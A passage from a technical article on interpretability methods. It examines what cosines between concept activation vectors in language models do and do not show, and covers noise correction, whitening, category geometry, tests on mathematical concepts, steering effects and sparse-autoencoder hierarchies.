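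*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) examines the queries and keys in attention heads. A head uses these vectors only through their dot products, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on. We can therefore multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its transposed inverse without changing what the model does. Rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. Cosines between queries or between keys thus partly reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

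Yao and colleagues also warn against comparing a probe's weights with a difference in means as if they were the same kind of vector. Suppose both are (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. If we measure the second coordinate in units ten times smaller, the difference in means becomes (1, 10), but the weights become (1, 0.1), because each unit now contributes less to the classifier's output. The cosine falls to 0.20, although neither the concept nor the classifier's decisions have changed. The comparison makes sense only if we have reason to trust the original units.

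### Noise

Random error in the vectors usually pulls their cosine towards zero. Let the *reliability* R of a vector be the expected cosine between two estimates of it from separate samples of examples. If the errors are independent and point in random directions, then

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R₁R₂)

If two vectors have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the square root of the product of the reliabilities is 0.6, so a true cosine of 0.5 appears as 0.3. Dividing the observed cosine by 0.6 recovers the true cosine. For two vectors learned from eight stories per side, each with a reliability of about 0.43, an observed cosine of 0.3 would correspond to a true cosine of about 0.7. When reliabilities are this low, small errors in estimating them change the corrected cosine a lot, and it can exceed 1.

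The correction fails if the two vectors share some of their error. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular true vectors of length 1, and the researchers subtract the average of the same small sample of baseline texts from each concept's average. Suppose also that the error in each of the three averages has a squared length of 0.5. The estimated vectors have an expected dot product of about 0.5, all of it from the baseline's error, and each has a squared length of about 2. Their cosine is therefore about 0.25, although the true cosine is 0. Using more baseline texts would reduce this effect, and using a separate baseline sample for each concept would remove it.

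The 1,036 concept directions of Scherbakov and colleagues are far more reliable. Vectors from separate sets of 250 stories per side had a median cosine of 0.988–0.990, depending on the model, compared with 0.994–0.995 for sets of 500. Doubling the number of stories halved the difference between the median cosine and 1, as expected for random error. The reliability of the vectors from all 1,000 stories should therefore be about 0.997, so noise would lower the cosine between two concepts by only about 0.3%.

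In smaller studies, noise could easily be mistaken for a finding. Some concepts needed far more stories than others for a reliable vector, and they were largely the same concepts in every model (rankings of concepts by reliability correlated at 0.91–0.95 between models). With too few stories, these concepts would have noisy vectors, and therefore low cosines with all the other concepts, in every model. Repeating the study with another model would then seem to confirm that these concepts are isolated.

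### How close are the 1,036 directions?

With so little noise, Scherbakov and colleagues could compare the concepts in detail. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with empathy versus indifference, 0.887 with emotional availability versus withdrawal and 0.850 with care versus harm. The warmth vector's median cosine with the other 1,035 vectors was 0.163. The cosines decreased gradually, with no clear gap between related and unrelated concepts.

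Scherbakov and colleagues checked that close neighbours were different directions by comparing the distance to each concept's nearest neighbour with the noise in the concept's own direction. They expressed both as the sine of an angle. They computed the cosine between neighbours from separate halves of the stories, so that shared errors couldn't raise it. The distance was more than 2.4 times the noise for every concept in all three models. For warmth and empathy, a cosine of 0.943 gives a distance of 0.33 and a reliability of 0.997 gives noise of 0.08, so the ratio should be about 4.

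This comparison covers only the noise from drawing different stories by the same two writing models. When two vectors for the same concept come from different writing models, their median cosine is about 0.87, which is lower than the 0.943 between warmth and empathy. A cosine of 0.943 can therefore distinguish two concepts within this dataset, but it is weak evidence of how close their vectors would be in another.

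Changing the prompt format also shifts the vectors, many of them in similar ways. Ten directions account for 71–75% of the total change. An error that many vectors share doesn't average out across concepts, and the formula for noise can't correct it.

Much of the similarity between concepts comes from a few broad contrasts. Scherbakov and colleagues scaled all 1,036 vectors to length 1 and broke them down into perpendicular components. In Qwen, the strongest component carried 23.8% of the total squared length, and the first six carried 64%. The strongest one runs roughly from bad to good. In Llama, "earning trust versus breaking trust" has a cosine of 0.90 with it, and "collaboration versus sabotage" has a cosine of 0.87. The cosine between the two concepts must therefore be at least 0.57. An analyst would have to remove this component before testing whether a model associates trust with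 collaboration in particular, and not just one good thing with another.

The sign of such a cosine depends on which side of the concept is named first. "Exploitation versus mutual respect" has a cosine of −0.80 with the same component, which is negative only because the bad side comes first. Listing it as "mutual respect versus exploitation" would make the cosine +0.80.

The pattern of cosines was almost the same in all three models. Scherbakov and colleagues took each concept's cosines with the other 1,035 concepts and correlated them between models, and the median rank correlation was 0.987. They conclude that one model can stand in for the others in broad questions about which concepts are close. But all the models processed the same stories, so some of the agreement may come from the stories' wording. Computing the same cosines from word counts alone would test this. Because these cosines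 barely differ between models, they are also poorly suited to finding associations particular to one model.

### What counts as a large cosine?

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a typical magnitude of 1/√4,096, or 0.016, and 95% of random pairs fall between −0.031 and 0.031. Researchers who compare many concepts have to allow for the number of comparisons. The 1,036 vectors form 536,130 pairs, and among that many random pairs, we would expect the largest cosine to be about 0.07.

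By this standard, a cosine of 0.1 is far too large to be chance. But almost any two real CAVs would pass such a test, because they aren't spread evenly over all the dimensions. Scherbakov and colleagues measured the spread in Qwen with the participation ratio,

N = (Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴

where σᵢ² is the squared length carried by component i. If k components were equally strong and the rest were zero, N would be k. For the 1,036 vectors, N is 10.3. For vectors of length 1, the average squared cosine over all pairs is 1/N, so the typical size of a cosine is 1/√10.3, or 0.31. That is about twenty times the value for random directions.

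How unusual a cosine is depends on the baseline. For two of the 500 Gemma vectors from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a cosine of 0.31 would be about 23 standard deviations from zero compared with random directions, but only one standard deviation above the mean for actual concepts. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* partly accounts for this by dividing each cosine by the standard deviation of a baseline.

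Two kinds of baseline are useful. Vectors learned from the same texts with shuffled labels show how large a cosine the procedure produces without any concept. Vectors for unrelated concepts, learned in the same way as the real pair, show whether a cosine is specific to that pair. The second baseline matters more for a claim of bias, because the claim is that "doctor", for example, is closer to "male" than two arbitrary concepts would be to each other.

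A cosine near zero is weak evidence that a model keeps two concepts separate. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) examined the perpendicular directions that Park and colleagues had reported and found such patterns "practically everywhere", even where they should not occur. According to Yao and colleagues, Golechha's team argues that near-perpendicular directions are common in high-dimensional spaces and that the transformation behind the causal inner product can also create them.

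### Perpendicular directions with correlated scores

Even an exact cosine of zero doesn't mean that the scores on two CAVs are unrelated. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the scores on the vectors w and c have the covariance

Cov(w · h, c · h) = wᵀ Σ c

This equals the ordinary dot product only if the activations vary equally and independently in all directions. Take the covariance matrix from the earlier example of correlated noise,

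Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8, so a text that scores high on one usually scores high on the other. Conversely, the directions (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) have a cosine of −0.62, but their scores are uncorrelated, because their covariance is −0.8 + 0.8 = 0.

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove a more general result for a linear classifier with weights w and a concept with the vector c, in a space with at least three dimensions. The classifier's output can depend statistically on the concept's score even when w and c are perpendicular, and it can be independent of the score when they are not.

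One half of the proof shows that scores along perpendicular directions can be dependent. It uses activations spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and takes the first two coordinates as the scores. If the first is 0.9, the second can't exceed √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, in magnitude. The two scores have zero correlation, so a check for correlation would miss this dependence. In thousands of dimensions this effect is tiny, and uneven covariance is the bigger concern in practice. The other half of the proof constructs activations whose scores along two vectors are independent although the vectors are not perpendicular.

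*Whitening* is one way to take the covariance into account. It transforms the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, without correlations. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes this for association tests on word embeddings. Directions with high variance dominate the ordinary cosine, and this can either exaggerate or hide a bias, depending on the words. After whitening, the cosine between two differences in means is

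uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v / √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u × vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

If Σ is the covariance within the groups, this equals the correlation between the scores of the two best linear classifiers. Whitening is therefore not a neutral correction. Suppose two concepts have the differences in means (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activations have the covariance above. The three measures then give three different answers:

| Measure | Value | Question it answers |
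|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0 | Does adding one vector change the score on the other? |
| Correlation of the scores | 0.8 | Do texts with a high score on one have a high score on the other? |
| Cosine after whitening | −0.8 | Do the scores of the two best linear classifiers rise together? |

An auditor who asks whether a model associates illness with poverty could find no association, a strong positive one or a strong negative one in the same activations. The correlation between the two concepts' scores also depends on the test texts. If illness and poverty often occur together in those texts, the scores will be correlated even if the model merely detects both accurately.

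### What to report with a cosine

Yao and colleagues recommend that every study of representations state what kind of object it examines, how it computes that object, where in the network the activations come from and what it claims about the object. They add that geometry found in one trained model needs to be stable across training runs before anyone treats it as more than a property of that model.

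Researchers who report a cosine between two CAVs should state the model, layer, token positions and fitting method. They should also give the baseline or, if the vectors are centred, the full list of concepts. For pairs of opposites, they should state which side is positive. If they use anything other than the ordinary inner product, they should give the formula and the data used to estimate the covariance. They should also report the reliability of each vector, the cosine after correction for noise, and the distribution of cosines for unrelated concepts.

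Scherbakov and colleagues provide most of this information for warmth and empathy. Their vectors are differences in mean activations at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, averaged over the tokens of stories presented as the model's own answers. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.943, both vectors are highly reliable, and the median cosine between warmth and the other concepts is 0.163. They do not provide the correlation between the two scores on ordinary text, or the cosine between a warmth vector from one writing model's stories and an empathy vector from the other model's stories. They have published the stories, so other researchers could compute both.

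## Do concept directions reproduce relations that are known to hold?

Nobody knows how closely a language model associates "doctor" with "male", so we can't check the cosine between their CAVs against a known answer. But we do know some relations between concepts. For example, every mammal is an animal, and in mathematics every field is a ring. If CAVs don't reproduce relations like these, we have less reason to trust what their geometry suggests about relations we can't check.

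Tests of whether concept directions reproduce known relations have to distinguish closeness, which is symmetric, from inclusion, which is not. For example, every field is a ring, but some rings, such as the integers, are not fields. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it can represent only closeness.

### Categories as perpendicular directions

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed a geometry that can represent one category's inclusion in another. They extended the causal inner product from contrasts such as male and female to categories such as "animal". They define a category as a set of single-token words, so "mammal" falls under "animal" because every word in the "mammal" set is also in the "animal" set.

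Their argument starts from steering. Adding a good vector for "animal" should make all animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. The vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word's token vector. Park and colleagues scale it so that this dot product equals the vector's own squared length. A typical mammal word is also an animal word, so if the vector for "mammal" resembles such a word, we get

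animal · mammal = ‖animal‖²

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

The vector for "mammal" is thus the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part. For example, "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.5 because they share the animal part. The theory also represents a set of alternatives, such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, as a polytope (a shape with flat sides) that has one corner for each alternative.

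Park and colleagues tested whether concept directions reproduce known relations using more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. In Gemma 2B, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero, as predicted. Categories near each other in WordNet also had higher cosines. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed those of reptile words relative to mammal words by an average of only −0.06. The change still varied across individual reptile-mammal word pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.22, so the direction did affect some of them.

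### Would made-up categories look the same?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such patterns are common in high-dimensional spaces, and this critique applies to categories too. Golechha's team found the same perpendicular directions and polytopes for categories filled with random words, and even for the token vectors of an untrained model.

The objection is hard to answer for polytopes, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and four random points in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions almost never do. The theory also makes the stronger prediction that the words of each category cluster at that category's corner. In reply to an early version of the critique, Park said that the words are slightly dispersed in practice.

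Perpendicular directions need a closer look. Whitening the token vectors, which the causal inner product requires, tends to make them nearly perpendicular to one another. Suppose the words "soup", "Tuesday", "envy" and "lamp" have perpendicular token vectors of length 1. Let one made-up category contain the first three words and a subcategory contain the first two. Averaging the words in each gives

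category: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0)

subcategory: (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0)

The dot product of the two vectors is 1/3, which is also the squared length of the category's vector. The difference between the two vectors is therefore exactly perpendicular to the category's vector. This happens because the larger set contains the smaller one, even though the categories mean nothing.

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper adds several. One replaces each category's parent with a random category. If all category vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between a parent and the difference between child and parent would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. The random parents gave cosines far from zero, so high dimension alone can't explain the near-zero cosines for real parents.

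Another baseline shuffles the token vectors among the words, turning real categories into nonsense ones like the example above. The cosine stayed near zero, as expected if the critique is right. Park and colleagues then computed each vector from a separately chosen 70% of the category's words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. With shuffled token vectors, the cosine moved to around −0.2, close to the −0.24 expected for perpendicular token vectors when the child has half as many words as its parent. With the real token vectors, it stayed near zero. Unlike the vector for a nonsense category, a real parent's vector evidently fits mammal words that weren't used to compute it.

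The critique had also cited sadness and joy as opposites that show the same pattern. When Park computed vectors for both from the critics' word lists, the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68. The pattern requires 0, and unrelated directions would give 0.71. The claim about perpendicular directions is therefore still supported in part, but only for single-token words at the model's output. Park and colleagues say their technique works only for the final layer, whereas most CAVs come from earlier layers.

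### Hierarchies from word statistics

Real structure in the token vectors could come from which words tend to occur near each other, without the model having a special way of representing categories. Nava and Wyart (2026) propose this simpler explanation in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. Words that are close in WordNet occur near each other more often, and this tendency falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the hierarchy. Word2vec, an older method for learning word embeddings, learns from these co-occurrence statistics.

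Suppose that "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" have a co-occurrence score of 1 with themselves, 0.4 with the other word in their group and 0.1 with the words in the other group:

M = [[1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1], [0.4, 1, 0.1, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1, 1, 0.4], [0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 1]]

The contrast between plants and animals, (1, 1, −1, −1), is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue 1 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. The contrast between flower and tree, (1, −1, 0, 0), has eigenvalue 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Embeddings built from this matrix therefore vary twice as much along the broad contrast as along the narrow one. Nava and Wyart prove that broader contrasts have larger eigenvalues in regular trees whenever co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. They found the same order in word2vec embeddings for many parts of WordNet and in Gemma 2B's token vectors.

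They conclude that the geometry is real but "need not reflect a hierarchy-specific functional mechanism". Their explanation also accounts only for how close two concepts are. The co-occurrence score can't show which concept includes the other, because "tree" occurs near "plant" exactly as often as "plant" occurs near "tree".

### A test with mathematical concepts

In November 2026, Gangloff published the most detailed test of whether CAVs themselves reproduce known relations. The test uses mathematical concepts, which suit the purpose because their definitions determine which concepts include others. It covers 201 concepts: 101 structures such as groups and metric spaces, 35 proof techniques, 24 constructions, 18 particular objects such as the integers, 14 properties and 9 theorems.

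An *inclusion graph* links each structure to the more general ones directly above it. For example, every field is an integral domain, and every integral domain is a ring. A structure's ancestors are all the structures above it. The distance between two structures is the number of links on the shortest path between them, ignoring which way the links point.

Gangloff computed centred difference-in-means vectors in four models. R1-Qwen-7B, R1-Qwen-32B and R1-Llama-8B are open models that DeepSeek trained to reason step by step, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the model from which R1-Qwen-7B was made. For comparison, Gangloff also built vectors from word statistics alone, by counting words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to terms that occur in few texts, and compressing the result to 512 numbers so that texts on the same subject have similar vectors even if they share no words.

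To allow for direction, Gangloff replaced the cosine with a ratio:

r(c → c′) = (v_c · v_c′) / D(c′)

The numerator is the average score of the texts about c on the vector for c′. D(c′) is the same average for the texts about c′, computed so that no text is scored on a vector built from it. Apart from noise, D(c′) is the squared length of v_c′. The ratio is 1 if texts about c score as high on c′ as texts about c′ do, and 0 if they score like the average text.

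In the toy example, the ratio is 1 from "mammal" to "animal" and 1/2 from "animal" to "mammal", while the cosine is 0.71 both ways. The ratios differ as they should for inclusion, because a text about mammals is also about animals, but a text about animals needn't be about mammals.

Gangloff tested inclusion in two ways, on 97 structures and 520 pairs of a structure and its ancestor:

- *Containment* compares ancestors with unrelated structures at the same distance. It is the share of comparisons in which the ancestor has the higher ratio.
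- *Directionality* is the share of ancestor pairs in which the ratio from the specific structure to the general one is higher than the ratio in the other order.

For both measures, 0.5 is chance.

### Distance without direction

The ratio fell steadily as the distance in the graph grew, so the vectors reflect how close two structures are. The ratio averaged 0.72–0.85 between a structure and its parent and 0.52–0.59 between a structure and an ancestor two steps away. In one layer of R1-Qwen-7B, it was 0.42 for ancestors three steps away and 0.26 for those five steps away.

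They showed no clear sign of inclusion. Across all models and the three layers tested, containment ranged from 0.49 to 0.55 and directionality from 0.54 to 0.59. The table gives the results for layer 16, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Vectors from | Directionality | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.56 (0.47–0.65) | 0.55 (0.43–0.66) |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.57 (0.48–0.66) | 0.50 (0.38–0.63) |
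| R1-Llama-8B | 0.57 (0.49–0.65) | 0.51 (0.39–0.64) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) | 0.52 (0.41–0.64) |
| Word statistics | 0.47 (0.38–0.58) | 0.50 (0.39–0.62) |

Every interval includes chance, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a weak effect. Directionality was slightly above 0.5 in all four models, but these aren't four independent results because the models processed the same texts. Gangloff got similar results with texts from Wikipedia. Dropping the texts that named an ancestor hardly changed the ratios.

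Directionality is also a weaker test than it may seem. The ratio has the same numerator in both orders, so when the numerator is positive, only the denominators determine which ratio is higher. The test then checks only whether the specific structure has the longer vector, regardless of the angle between the two. A vector's length also depends on how varied the texts about the concept are, which could hide a real difference.

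Gangloff also tried Park and colleagues' method for computing category vectors. The cosine between a parent and the difference between child and parent was −0.67 to −0.68, and it was −0.70 when unrelated concepts replaced the parents. Both results are close to the −0.71 expected if parent and child vectors are perpendicular, and far from the predicted 0. This doesn't refute Park and colleagues' result for token vectors, because Gangloff applied the method to texts and to layers inside the network. Estimating each vector from at most 90 texts may also have added enough noise to make parents and children look unrelated.

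Concept vectors only weakly reproduce the way mathematical definitions build on one another. A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse, and a ring adds the same requirement to a semiring. If that requirement had its own direction, the difference between the monoid and group vectors would resemble the difference between the semiring and ring vectors, much as "king" minus "man" resembles "queen" minus "woman" in word vectors. Over 21 such pairs, differences that add the same requirement had an average cosine of only 0.03–0.06, compared with 0.005–0.014 for different requirements. For vectors based on word statistics, the cosine for the same requirement was 0.17.

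### What the words already contain

Word statistics matched or beat the models' vectors in other comparisons too. They separated texts about one concept from all other texts with an AUC of 0.98, while the models' vectors reached 0.72–0.79 over most of the network. Part of this gap arose because the models' vectors used only the last token. The AUC rose to 0.95–0.97 when Gangloff averaged the activations over all tokens. However, averaging the input embeddings, before the model had done any processing, already gave 0.90–0.91.

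The models' vectors contain some information that word counts don't. Among texts with about the same word-statistics score, the vectors still separated concepts with an AUC of 0.59–0.64. But this extra information was unrelated to distance in the graph. Once Gangloff removed the part of the ratios that word statistics predict, the remainder no longer fell with distance.

The same was true when the models solved problems. Gangloff collected 360 chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and checked whether the vectors detected the proof technique in use. Their AUC was 0.74–0.80 overall and 0.67–0.75 when the model never named the technique. Word statistics did about as well (0.78–0.80 and 0.70–0.73), because an unnamed proof by induction still contains phrases such as "base case". Within one area of mathematics, the vectors did no better than chance after Gangloff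 removed what word statistics explain.

The models could have a much richer representation of closeness that happens to agree with the word counts, and Gangloff notes that the comparison can't rule this out. The study also concerns the words in the texts used to compute the vectors, whereas Nava and Wyart concern the words in the training data. Either set of words could make related concepts look close, but only the effect of the first would change if researchers collected different texts to compute the vectors.

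### Reading vectors and writing vectors

Researchers often validate a CAV by steering with it, so Gangloff also tested whether the mathematical vectors make a model write about their concepts. The comparison requires a direction that is known to do so. For a single token, Gangloff finds this *writing vector* by working backwards from the output. Apart from a rescaling step, the token's logit is the dot product of the final activation with a fixed vector u. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change δ at a middle layer into the resulting change in the final activation, averaged over ordinary news texts. The logit then changes in proportion to

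u · (Jδ) = (Jᵀu) · δ

For a δ of fixed length, this is largest when δ points along Jᵀu, the writing vector. When a name had several tokens, Gangloff used the first, which is only a rough substitute.

The table compares mathematical concepts with 48 emotions. The cosines are averages for emotions and medians for mathematics. Gangloff counted a concept as identified if its own writing vector, out of those of 12 concepts, had the highest cosine with its CAV. Chance is 8%, and these figures cover only concepts with single-token names. The last two rows give the median rank of the concept's name when all tokens are sorted by how much adding the CAV raised their log-probability. For mathematics, these rows exclude names that are also everyday words.

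| | Emotions | Mathematical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with writing vector, R1-Qwen-7B | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Cosine with writing vector, R1-Qwen-32B | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Correctly identified, R1-Qwen-7B | 75% | 36% |
| Correctly identified, R1-Qwen-32B | 78% | 28% |
| Rank of the name, R1-Qwen-7B | 46–60 | 1,500–3,800 |
| Rank of the name, R1-Qwen-32B | 20–40 | 16,000–29,000 |

The writing vector put the name at a median rank of 1 in every group. For mathematics, most cosines between the CAV and the writing vector were about the size expected for unrelated directions. A CAV with a cosine of 0.02 has to be 50 times as strong as the writing vector to promote the name equally, and the text becomes incoherent long before that. With a cosine of 0.09, it has to be 11 times as strong. Across 48 mathematical concepts, those with higher cosines got better ranks, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.85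 in absolute value.

Noise doesn't explain the low cosines. Two estimates of the same mathematical vector, made from separate halves of the texts, have a cosine of about 0.70. That much noise would only reduce the vector's cosine with an error-free vector to √0.70, or about 0.84, of its noise-free value. The emotion vectors didn't have an advantage from their texts either, because the emotion texts never named the emotion, while many of the mathematical texts named their concept.

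Gangloff suggests that the difference lies in the words that come next. An emotion affects the tone of almost every word, but a mathematical text often continues with a connecting word such as "therefore", whatever its topic. If so, techniques with their own vocabulary should be easier to write with, but this has not been tested.

### Weak effects from steering

When Gangloff had the models generate text, the mathematical vectors had small effects within a narrow range of strengths. In one test, a model continued a text about a specific concept while Gangloff added the vector for its parent concept. In R1-Qwen-32B, this moved the activations of the resulting text towards the parent at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55 times the typical length of an activation. In R1-Qwen-7B, the range began at 0.36. Stronger steering made the text incoherent.

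Within the range, adding the vector raised R1-Qwen-7B's use of the parent's name from 0.51 to 0.69–0.73 times per 100 words. Subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.33–0.43. On prompts unrelated to the concepts, such as "How many seconds are in a week?", the name almost never appeared, with or without steering.

A second model judged whether the steered texts were more about the concept. On the unrelated prompts, it detected when Gangloff inserted a single sentence about the concept, even one that didn't name the concept. Steering moved the activations further than that sentence did (0.21 standard deviations compared with 0.15). A researcher who relied on the activations would therefore have counted the steering as a success, but the second model detected no difference in the text.

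By contrast, an earlier study of emotion vectors in another model reported large changes in behaviour at a strength of only 0.05. Gangloff treats this comparison as only a rough indication because the models, layers and measured effects differ.

Writing vectors are poor at detecting concepts in activations. Gangloff projected R1-Qwen-7B's activations onto the writing vector of a concept the model was about to name for the first time. Sixty-four tokens before the name, the projection distinguished the passage from earlier parts of the same chain of thought with an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.53 for the preceding words. Removing the writing vector while the model wrote made it use the word much less, but the text stayed coherent and expressed the idea in other words, so the vector controls the word more than the idea.

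### Membership in the same models

A vector might fail to express inclusion because the model doesn't represent inclusion. To check this, Gangloff turned to a related asymmetric relation, whether a particular object belongs to a structure. An abelian group, for example, is a group in which the order of combining two elements doesn't matter. The integers under addition are an abelian group, but S₃, the group of rearrangements of three objects, is not, because swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from making the swaps in the opposite order.

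Gangloff trained a linear probe to predict, from the activation at the last token, whether statements such as "ℤ is an abelian group" are true (ℤ is the integers). The training data excluded statements about the structure being tested. The test counted only true members of that structure and near misses, which belong to the parent structure but not to the structure itself. For example, S₃ is a group but not an abelian group. The AUC was about 0.85 in R1-Qwen-7B and 0.98 in R1-Qwen-32B, compared with 0.20 for a probe on word counts.

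Some objects belong to many structures and others to few, so a probe could score fairly well using the object alone. Gangloff checked this by comparing only statements about the same object, and the AUC was still 0.90–0.91 and 0.98. The activations therefore contain information about whether a particular object belongs to a particular structure.

The ordinary concept vectors did poorly on membership, with AUCs of 0.44–0.67. "ℤ is not a field" scored about the same on "field" as "ℤ is a field". Texts about S₃ scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers, probably because S₃ is the standard first example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it often discuss the property. Gangloff concludes that the vectors measure what a text is about, not what is true. The two are hard to tell apart for emotions, because a text about anger is usually also angry.

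### Which choices are at fault?

Gangloff then computed new vectors, again as differences in means, from questions such as "Is ℤ a field?", using the activation at the last token of the object's name. Each structure's vector was the average activation for objects that belong to it minus the average for objects that don't. On objects left out of the calculation, the new vectors had an AUC of 0.82–0.89, compared with 0.44–0.52 for the ordinary concept vectors. On longer texts about the objects, the new vectors' AUC was 0.73–0.89.

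Gangloff concludes that the choice of texts, token position and reference caused the problem, rather than averaging itself. The last token may be a good place to look for an emotion, since an emotion can affect a whole text, but a mathematical property belongs to an object, so the object's name may be a better place to look for it. But the study changed all three choices at once, so Gangloff proposes testing every combination separately.

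The result shows that a difference in means can carry information about membership. But Gangloff sorted the objects by membership to compute the new vectors, which gave them an advantage. The ordinary vectors came from texts about a structure, and their contrast sets did not indicate which objects belong to it.

The new vectors may also detect something simpler than membership. At the object's name, the model hasn't yet processed the name of the structure, so the activation is the same whichever structure the question mentions next. A vector for "field" could do well by separating number systems from other kinds of object. Closely matched pairs, such as the integers and S₃ for "abelian group", are a stricter test, and on the longer texts the vectors got at most two of six such pairs right. Gangloff didn't test whether the new vectors recover inclusion between structures, which the ordinary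 vectors had failed to recover.

Another way to account for a relation's direction is to learn a map from one representation to another instead of comparing two vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) maps a specific concept's representation at an earlier layer to a more general concept's representation at a later layer, for example from "Babe Ruth" to "baseball player". This method can handle names that span several tokens. It also suits the relation, because many players share a category and so the category can't be mapped back to a single player.

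Gangloff lists further limits. The largest model has 32 billion parameters, language models wrote most of the texts, and some negative results come from small samples, such as 12 pairs for steering and 14 definitions. Emotions and mathematics haven't gone through the same steering tests. The findings therefore serve mainly as a warning about one common method, which averages the last-token activations of texts about a concept and subtracts the average over all concepts.

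### Hierarchies in sparse autoencoders

SAEs let us measure how often one feature is active when another is, and this measure can be asymmetric. Suppose a feature for tennis is active on 100 pictures, and a feature for tennis rackets is active on 20 of these and no others. The tennis feature is always active when the racket feature is, but the racket feature is active only 20% of the time that the tennis feature is, so the tennis feature is the more general one.

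Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six kinds of SAE. One kind has a built-in hierarchy, and they used this measure to look for a hierarchy in the other five. They trained the SAEs on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and the image part of Gemma 4 E2B. They then checked, among other things, whether children are more specific than their parents, whether siblings are similar, and whether the activity of parents and children rises together.

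Many features formed sensible groups even in a standard SAE, but most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was an SAE trained to rebuild each activation under several limits on the number of active features. In its hierarchy for CLIP, "birds" included chickens, which in turn included roosters, hens and eggs. The same hierarchy also put angels under birds, and swimming pools and billiards under "pool". CLIP learns from pictures and their captions, so two things that look different can be close because they share a word.

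The main obstacle is *absorption*, in which a specific feature becomes active and the general one doesn't. The toy vectors from the start of the section show why training encourages this. An SAE can rebuild the activation (1, 1, 0) with one "mammal" feature in that direction, or with an "animal" feature (1, 0, 0) plus a feature (0, 1, 0) for what sets mammals apart. Both are exact, but training penalises every active feature, so it favours using the "mammal" feature alone, which leaves "animal" inactive on a mammal.

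Grandien and colleagues also describe a softer form, in which both features are active but the parent weakens as the child strengthens. Building the hierarchy into the SAE didn't solve the problem. One such design activated parents and children together, but their activation strengths were still poorly correlated, and the children were hardly ever more specific than their parents.

These results come from image representations, and for most designs the hierarchy also depends on how Grandien and colleagues constructed it. They linked two features only if the general one was usually active when the specific one was. Severe absorption removes the link because this condition fails, so a missing link doesn't show that the underlying model represents the two concepts as unrelated.

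## Does similarity predict how two concepts act together in the model?

An auditor who finds that the CAVs for "illness" and "poverty" are close usually wants to know how the model uses the two concepts together, for example whether it writes more about poverty when a prompt mentions an illness. Many people infer from the cosine that concepts with close directions influence each other and that concepts with perpendicular directions are independent. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) connects this reading to the proposal by Park and colleagues that concepts which can vary independently have perpendicular directions. Steering one concept would then leave the others unchanged. The paper also notes that three independent concepts cannot all have perpendicular directions in two dimensions.

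### Testing for cross-effects

A *cross-effect* test steers the model with one concept's vector and measures how strongly another concept appears in the output. If E_B(λ) is the average strength of concept B when we steer with A's vector at strength λ, then

cross-effect of A on B = E_B(λ) − E_B(0)

Measuring A in the same way gives the self-effect, which shows whether the steering worked. Dividing the cross-effect by the self-effect shows how selective the steering was. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* reports a similar ratio, 0.72–0.81, for its two dimensions of cultural values, where 0 would mean that each could be changed without changing the other.

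The geometric reading makes a prediction for each kind of pair:

| | Steering with A changes B | Steering with A doesn't change B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are close | Supports the geometric reading | Counts against it |
| A and B are perpendicular | Counts against it | Supports the geometric reading |

Testing one pair of concepts can't settle whether similarity predicts how they act together, because the useful version of the claim is about pairs in general. A missing effect counts against the claim only if the vector affects its own concept, and an unexpected effect counts against it only if random directions of the same length don't produce the same effect.

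At the layer where we add the vector, the geometric reading is true by arithmetic. For CAVs a and b of length 1, steering changes the score on b by

b · (h + λa) − b · h = λ cos(a, b)

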